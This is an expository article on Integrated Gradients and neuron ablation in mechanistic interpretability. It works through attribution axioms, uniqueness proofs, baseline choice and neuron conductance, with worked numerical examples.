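# Integrated Gradients and ablation: testing which neurons a network needs for a behaviour

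## Neurons, circuits and the three stages of the test

Integrated Gradients and ablation are two techniques for finding which parts of an artificial neural network produce a particular behaviour. Integrated Gradients (IG) calculates a score for each part's contribution to the behaviour, while ablation switches parts off and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a network computes its output, whereas behavioural testing examines only the output.

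Researchers often use Integrated Gradients and ablation one after the other. They score the neurons, silence the highest scorers to see whether the behaviour fails, and then look for a small group of neurons that produces the behaviour without the rest. The sequence grew out of separate works rather than a single founding paper, and the details vary a good deal between teams.

### Neurons and gradients

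A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming list, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5 has activation 5.5 on the inputs (3, 1) and activation 0 on the inputs (0, 1). Training fixes the weights and the constant, but the activation depends on the input, so it only makes sense to talk about a neuron's activation on a particular piece of text or image.

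A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and later layers use the activations of earlier ones. A forward pass is one computation through all the layers, from input to output.

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes in response to a small change in that activation, with the rest of the network recomputed. If the gradient is 0.4, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.004. Backpropagation, the same algorithm used to train networks, computes this rate for every neuron in a single backward pass. The rate holds only near the current activation. Silencing a neuron usually changes its activation by a lot, and the rate can be quite different over that range.

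### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From there on, every component adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, but a late layer can pick up what a much earlier layer added. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the stream $h$:

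$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads. Several run in parallel in each layer, and each copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. In a sentence about Mary and John, the network needs an attention head to carry "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the position where it predicts the next word.

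The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which contains the neurons and works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies the nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers that go into the second multiplication are the neurons' activations. Each neuron therefore adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream, and setting the activation to zero removes only that neuron's contribution.

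It matters that researchers take the activations before the second matrix rather than after it. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat a single neuron as a unit, whereas the second matrix mixes all the neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that activations from before the mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. A neuron can matter for a behaviour and still be hard to name because, as Barez and colleagues note, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that humans see as unrelated.

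An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models of two to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### Turning a behaviour into a metric

Scoring and silencing both need a metric, which is a single number that goes up when the behaviour is present and down when it is absent. A behaviour such as "the model can name the capital of France" must be expressed as a number before we can take its gradient.

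Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A good metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Stockholm". If the two are 15.2 and 11.2, the metric is 4.0, and because logits are on a logarithmic scale, "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "Stockholm". The metric is paired with a contrasting prompt, "The capital of Sweden is", on which it should be negative.

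Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the effect of components that raise both, such as those that make the next word more likely to be a city, a capital or an English noun. This leaves the components that bear on France as opposed to Sweden. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to one of the main silencing techniques, give another reason to prefer logit differences. Components add to the stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so each component's share stays roughly the same whatever the others are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even less suitable, because it doesn't change until the effect is big enough to flip the answer.

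In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so judging by probability would have made the model seem much less reliable at telling the two names apart.

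The choice of metric can change which components look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the attention heads behind this same name task. Two known heads push against the right answer. When they made their contrasting prompts by swapping names, Zhang and Nanda found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference has a weakness too. It rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

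### Circuits

A network's calculation forms a graph. The nodes are components (neurons, attention heads or whole MLP blocks, depending on the level of detail), and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first feeds into the second. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and their circuit for the name task had 26 attention heads. Work on neurons often tracks only the nodes. Li and Subramani, for instance, treat a circuit as the set of selected components and take the connections between them from the full graph.

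To test whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, Wang and colleagues run the circuit on its own. They feed an input to the whole network with every node outside the circuit knocked out, then read the logits as usual. This lets them compute the metric for the circuit and compare it with the full model's value.

### The three stages on a model with 10,000 neurons

In an example with invented figures, a small language model has 10,000 neurons. The metric is the model's score for the right capital minus its score for the wrong one. Over 200 prompts about capital cities, the metric averages 4.0.

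Stage one scores all 10,000 neurons. IG adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. A cruder score, which illustrates the idea, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the France prompt and 1.0 on the Sweden prompt, and its gradient is 0.4, its estimated contribution to the metric is 0.8. The researcher averages each neuron's scores over the prompts and sorts the neurons by their average.

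This stage picks out the neurons that probably matter, before anyone intervenes on the network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used the cruder score in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, and they say explicitly that it approximates a neuron's causal role but does not test it.

In stage two, the researcher silences the top 50 neurons together by overwriting their activations with a fixed or unrelated value, then measures the metric again. Suppose it falls from 4.0 to 0.5. Silencing any 50 neurons might damage the network, so the researcher also silences 50 picked at random from the other 9,950, preferably several times. If the metric stays near 3.9, the damage came from the particular neurons in the top 50. If it falls to 1.0, the ranking has shown very little. Li and Subramani include this control in their measure of necessity, which is the accuracy left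 after silencing a random set of the same size and make-up, minus the accuracy left after silencing the circuit, all divided by the original accuracy.

Stage two tests whether the network needs these neurons for the behaviour. Han and colleagues ran a large version of this test on six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they took the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with values from an alternative version of the input, and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain (language, say, or formal reasoning) and by 2.5% when they came from different ones. Testing on other tasks shows whether the neurons serve one kind of task or are important to all of them, which a random control cannot show.

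In stage three, the researcher reverses the intervention, keeping the 50 neurons and silencing the other 9,950. If the metric is now 3.7, and the researcher decided beforehand that anything above 3.6, or 90% of the original, counts as keeping the behaviour, then the 50 neurons are enough. To find out how few neurons can produce the behaviour without the others, the researcher then silences one of the 50 as well. If the metric holds, that neuron stays silenced; if it drops to 2.9, the researcher restores the neuron and tries another. Perhaps 18 neurons remain when no more can be removed. It is harder to show that such a set is the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient without claiming to have found the smallest.

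A set can pass stage two and fail stage three. If the 50 neurons alone had given a metric of 1.0, the network would still need them, but they would depend on others left out of the set. The researcher would then try the top 100 or 200. Arora and colleagues test top-scoring sets of different sizes in this way, with everything else silenced. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the parents"), about 200 neurons, ranked by a faster scoring method than IG, came close to reproducing the full model's metric.

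### Why scoring comes first

Stage one gives only estimates, so why not skip it, silence neurons from the start and rely on the results?

Silencing neurons one at a time takes too many runs in a large network. Each neuron needs one forward pass per prompt, so the imagined model needs 10,000 × 200, or two million, which is tolerable for a small network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Testing each activation takes its own forward pass.

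Testing neurons one at a time is also not enough. Two neurons may do the same job, so that silencing either one alone changes nothing but silencing both breaks the behaviour. Catching every such case requires testing sets of neurons, and $n$ neurons form $2^n$ sets. Ten neurons form 1,024 sets, twenty form over a million, and for 10,000 the number of sets has 3,011 digits. Testing only sets of exactly 50 of those 10,000 neurons hardly helps, since there are still around $10^{135}$ of them.

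Gradient methods score every neuron at once instead of testing each one separately. Kramár and colleagues note that the crude score needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. IG takes several times more computation because it repeats the gradient calculation at several points along a path; Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes. On the imagined model, IG scoring, a silencing test with one random control, and a single sweep of shrinking from 50 neurons would take roughly 15,000 passes, compared with two million for the singles-only search.

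The crude score is less accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared it with exact measurements and found that the estimates can be far off, though the error is uneven across components. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the scores as a filter, then checking each candidate by a real intervention, starting with the highest score. This catches neurons whose scores are too high, wasting only one test on each, but it misses neurons whose scores are too low, because they are never tested. Stage three offers some protection because it silences everything outside the chosen set, so the metric will usually fall if the scores missed something important.

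## Integrated Gradients and its axioms

The crude score uses the gradient at a single point, so if that gradient is misleading, the score is too. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to attribute a network's output to its input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Later work extended it to hidden neurons using the same mathematics.

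Integrated Gradients takes a function $F$ that maps $n$ features to one number, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and a baseline $x'$. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of whatever matters in $x$. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers that divides the credit for the output among the features. The baseline is needed because assigning credit or blame involves a comparison. Someone who blames a crash on an icy road, for example, is comparing it with a dry road.

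At the time, researchers often judged an attribution method by altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output fell. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this test because an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They therefore wrote down properties, or axioms, that any sensible attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. Stage two of the neuron pipeline resembles the test they distrusted.

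### A flat gradient and its repair

Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. When $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so multiplying the gradient there by the change in $x$ gives a score of 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, so using it instead gives a score of 2, twice the real change.

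IG averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of this interval and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives 1, the correct answer.

With many features, IG moves all of them from baseline to input together, in a straight line. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

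The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black image as the baseline, increasing $\alpha$ amounts to slowly turning up the brightness. Computers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. On the one-ReLU network, if we take the gradient at the kink to be 0, the sum is 0.8 with ten points, 0.9 with twenty and 0.98 with a hundred. Arora and colleagues used ten points to score neurons.

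### Completeness

The most useful property of IG is completeness: the attributions of all the features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output partway along the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')$$

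The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one IG score per feature, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Because of completeness, each score can be read as a share of the change in the metric. If a metric is 4.0 on a prompt and 0.2 at the baseline, the scores add up to 3.8, and a word with a score of 1.9 accounts for half of the change. In a chemistry network that predicted whether a molecule was active, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, because if the scores do not add up to roughly the change in the metric, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

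Strictly, the proof needs a function with a gradient everywhere, and a ReLU has none at its kink. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Sundararajan and colleagues were wrong to assume that a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere was enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and has slope 0 almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by assuming that there is a limit to how steep the function can get, which is true of common networks, and that the function has a gradient at almost every point on the line from baseline to input.

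That second assumption can fail. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever its inputs are equal, so on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it has no gradient anywhere and IG is undefined. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the programmer writes the function. If the software uses 0 as the gradient of ReLU at its kink, writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives $x_2$ all the credit, while writing it as the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives $x_1$ all the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that if we smooth the kinks of a ReLU network and then gradually reduce the smoothing, the IG scores converge to those of the original network, provided the line doesn't run along a kink.

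### The other axioms

*Sensitivity (a)* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this axiom on the one-ReLU network. IG satisfies it because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every unchanged feature, so the whole difference in output is attributed to the one that changed. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness alone implies Sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, since a complete method could still attribute the entire difference to unchanged features.

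*Sensitivity (b)*, which economists call the dummy axiom, requires a feature's attribution to be 0 if $F$ does not depend on that feature. For $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$, the second feature gets an attribution of 0 even if $x_2$ moves from 0 to 100, because the gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_2$ is 0 all along the line.

*Linearity* requires the attributions for $aF + bG$ to be $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$. Suppose the word "France" in a prompt has an attribution of 2.5 for the logit of "Paris" and −0.5 for the logit of "Stockholm". Its attribution for the first logit minus the second must then be 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3.0. IG satisfies this axiom because differentiation and integration are both linear, so a researcher can compute attributions for a logit difference directly or subtract one logit's attributions from the other's.

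*Implementation Invariance* requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input, even if their internals differ. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which weights it produced. IG satisfies this axiom because it needs only the gradients of $F$ with respect to its inputs, which depend only on the function.

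*Symmetry-Preservation* requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes $F$ and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. For example, suppose both features of the S-shaped function $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the input. They are equal at every point on the straight line between the two, so their gradients are equal and IG gives them the same score.

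### Methods that break an axiom

Plain gradients are not alone in failing Sensitivity (a). Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older ways of highlighting pixels, modify the backward pass so that negative signals do not get through a ReLU. Consider this network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1$ at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Both methods still give $x_2$ a score of 0 on every input, because $x_2$ can only lower the output and so the signal that travels back to it is negative. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, doesn't guarantee a nonzero score either, because the network's output may be completely flat in the neighbourhood it samples.

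DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) get past flat regions by taking large steps. DeepLIFT gives each neuron a discrete gradient, meaning the change in its output between baseline and input divided by the change in what goes into it. It then multiplies these slopes backwards through the network, much as backpropagation multiplies gradients. This satisfies completeness but breaks Implementation Invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a second network:

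$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. When $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and when $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are 0. Both networks return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because along the line the output stays at 0 until halfway, after which the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, gives the same answer for $f$. The value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 1/2. $x_1$ raised that value by 3 and $x_2$ lowered it by 1, so their attributions are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. For $g$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 1, and $x_1$ raised it by 2 while $x_2$ lowered it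 by 1, so DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks.

The cause is the chain rule, which holds for true gradients but not in general for discrete ones. With true gradients, the slope from an input to the output is the same whatever intermediate quantities one multiplies through. Sundararajan and colleagues express the failure as an inequality between one ratio and a product of two others:

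$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}$$

Here $g$, $h$ and $f$ are successive quantities in one network, and $\Delta$ is the change in each between two whole inputs. The inequality is wrong as written, because the two $h$ terms cancel. The problem arises only when several inputs feed into one neuron, as in the example. DeepLIFT measures the slope of the outer ReLU as $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together, then applies that slope to each input's share separately. Moving the constant −1 to a different place in the network changes how much of the ReLU's flat part the change in its input crosses, and so changes the slope.

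The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation-invariant. The figures above come from that rule, so the claim can't be right for ReLU networks in general.

### Why a straight line?

Many methods share IG's good properties. A path method goes from baseline to input along any curve $\gamma$, and gives feature $i$ the score

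$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

The proof of completeness also works for a curved path, but the individual scores depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this using $F = x_1 x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so the two always add up to 1. The straight line gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1/2 each, the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives 1/3 and 2/3, and moving $x_1$ all the way first and then $x_2$ gives 0 and 1.

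Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with results from economics on cost sharing. Suppose several parties share a project, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting their demands. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved a theorem about which ways of dividing that cost satisfy a short list of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues take it to mean that any attribution method with four of the properties above (Completeness, Linearity, Sensitivity (b) and Implementation Invariance) must be a path method. They say the theorem carries over because cost sharing is the same mathematical problem as attribution, with demands in place of features and a baseline of zero demand. IG corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, under which each party pays its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand as everyone's demands grow from zero in proportion.

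They then argue that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Suppose a path from all zeros to all ones is not straight. Then there are two features, $x_i$ and $x_j$, for which $x_i$ is larger than $x_j$ along a stretch of the path, and the two are equal at both ends of that stretch. Let $a$ be their shared value at the start and $b$ their shared value at the end. Consider a function that equals $(x_i - a)(x_j - a)$ over this stretch and is constant before and after it. Swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged, so they should get equal credit. But their scores are again the areas on either side of the path, and these are unequal because the path stays on one side of the diagonal of the square from $(a, a)$ to $(b, b)$.

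### Two fair ways to split a minimum

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley–Shubik method also satisfies all their axioms if we allow averages over several paths. This method switches features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over every possible order.

IG and Shapley–Shubik give different scores for $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On IG's straight line, $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, so the minimum is always $x_1$. The gradient is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the scores are (1, 0). Shapley–Shubik changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. Whichever input changes last raises the minimum from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, so the average is (1/2, 1/2).

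Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". IG credits the feature that is limiting the output at each point on the path, while Shapley–Shubik credits both because neither achieves anything without the other. This matters when using IG to choose what to silence, because setting $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0 even though its IG score is 0. The scores can also be unstable. At (1, 1.01) IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it gives it all to $x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that the rate at which IG scores change with the input is bounded for functions with well-behaved gradients, but may be unbounded for functions with ReLUs or maxima.

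In practice, IG takes less computation than averaging over feature orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Sampling a few orders helps, but each one still takes 10,000 calls to the network.

### Gaps in the uniqueness argument

Both halves of the argument for the straight line have gaps. Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem relies on assumptions that make sense for costs but not for networks. Friedman considers only functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative, because higher demand never lowers the total cost. In a network, however, adding a word can easily lower a score.

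Their counterexample again uses $F = x_1 x_2$, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 on the second as $x_1$ increases, and falls by 1 on the third as $x_2$ decreases. The scores are therefore (1, −1), which add up to 0, the difference in output between input and baseline. The method satisfies all four axioms. However, the function never falls when either feature rises, and $x_2$ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. A method that uses a path on which no feature reverses direction could not give a negative score here, and neither could an average of such methods. Friedman's theorem is about those methods and their averages, so the claim that the four axioms allow only them is false.

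Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim holds with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature, at least for smooth functions and, under some conditions, for ReLU networks. Without the extra axiom, nobody knows whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods.

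Lerma and Lucas found the other gap in the claim that IG is unique. Symmetry-Preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Otherwise, the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas give a rule for two features that produces a straight path in the symmetric case and a curved one otherwise. For example, its path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) passes through (0.4375, 0.1875) at the halfway point, where the straight line is at (0.5, 0.25). This rule refutes uniqueness, although they describe it as artificial and see no reason to prefer it to IG.

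### New routes to the same formula

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four sets of axioms that each uniquely determine IG. The first closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units not change its score. For example, a model's attributions should be the same whether temperature is given in Fahrenheit or Celsius. If every feature differs between baseline and input, rescaling can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. All features then share the same baseline value and the same input value, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and converting back to the original units keeps it straight.

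| Methods under consideration | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single, steadily moving path | Symmetry-Preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that score features against a baseline | Linearity, Completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods that score features against a baseline | Linearity, Completeness, Sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity (and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
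| All such methods, on smooth functions that have a convergent Taylor series | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The unfamiliar axioms do most to distinguish IG from other attribution methods. Under proportionality, if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature gets credit in proportion to its size. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 64 at (1, 3). IG gives the features 16 and 48, a ratio of one to three, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives them 19 and 45. Proportionality is natural when the features are investments in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a network.

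Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function's slope in feature $i$ is nowhere greater than another function's slope in feature $j$, then feature $i$ gets no more credit per unit of change than feature $j$. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$, IG gives 100/101 of the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. No theorem can settle which split is fairer, so someone who prefers the equal split has a reason to reject IG.

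Sarpong and Commey object more broadly that "each characterization fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". They are right about the class, since all four results consider only methods that give each feature one number relative to a baseline, and the first considers only single paths. But the objection about the path applies only to the first result. In the other three, the straight line follows from the axioms without anyone assuming a path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is one best attribution method, since economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property.

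Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post explaining why the AI safety organisation adopted IG, makes an argument about the inside of networks. We can describe a layer's activations in many coordinate systems. If we rotate the axes so that the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, because the activation is zero along the others. Apollo Research argues that only the straight-line path has this property. The proof uses Friedman's theorem without the extra axiom, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found. The motivation also fits the residual stream better than it fits neurons, whose separate nonlinear functions pick out particular axes. One reader of the post objected that we neither need nor want completeness. The reply was that scores without some such bound can hardly be called attributions.

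Researchers continue to try alternatives to the straight path, which can pass through half-dark images. Such images may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's gradients there may mean little. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues that straight paths can produce flawed attributions and follows curved ones, which preserve symmetry for the functions it considers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) builds its path from a matrix decomposition of the difference between input and baseline, and keeps completeness, Implementation Invariance and a form of symmetry. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) accounts for known dependencies between features, examines each axiom and gives up one. Researchers use the axioms to check new methods, even when they don't accept the uniqueness argument.

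### The choice of baseline

The axioms do not determine which baseline to use, and the choice can greatly change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $F = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in $F$ from different starting points.

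Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the attributions sum to roughly the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that image would reflect its peculiarities. For vision they suggest a black image, although random noise also qualifies, and for text they suggest replacing each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so they treat zero as the limiting case of an unimportant word.

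With a black baseline, any black pixel in the input gets a score of zero because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues remark that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird. Some researchers average the results from a black and a white baseline, and others average over many training images used as baselines. The averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

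Averaging therefore changes what the scores explain. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines along the line between the original baseline and the input, and derives that the total falls short by exactly the average output at the sampled points minus the output at the original baseline. For the one-ReLU network, with points spread evenly from 0 to 2, the average output is 0.75, so the method gives $x$ a score of 0.25, while IG gives 1.

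For a language model, the baseline can also be a second prompt. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Stockholm" is 4.0 on the France prompt and −3.0 on the Sweden prompt. With the Sweden prompt as the baseline, the scores add up to 7.0 and explain why the model treats the two prompts differently. With zero embeddings as the baseline, the scores would also include the effect of any difference between an ordinary sentence and no input.

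The usual baselines inside a network are zero and the average activation over a dataset, and Apollo Research found problems with both. Feeding one layer's average activation into the next layer generally does not produce that next layer's average activation, so scores measured from averages do not add up consistently from one layer to the next. Zero can have the same problem, because some nonlinear functions do not return zero when given zero. The sigmoid returns 0.5. Apollo Research still adopted IG, but said it had no principled way to choose the baseline.

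## Scoring hidden neurons with Integrated Gradients

A researcher who plans to ablate neurons needs scores for neurons rather than for pixels or words. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) derives these by splitting up the scores that IG assigns to the inputs. A neuron's conductance is the part of the inputs' attribution that flows through it to the output.

### Splitting the credit with the chain rule

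Suppose every route from input to output passes through one hidden layer with neurons $y_1, y_2, \dots$. The chain rule then splits the gradient for each input feature into one term per neuron:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1} + \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_2} + \cdots$$

IG averages the left-hand side along the line from baseline to input. If we keep only the term for neuron $y_j$ and add up over the input features, we get that neuron's total conductance:

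$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are those at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Adding up the conductances of the whole layer puts the split gradient back together, so completeness carries over from IG:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

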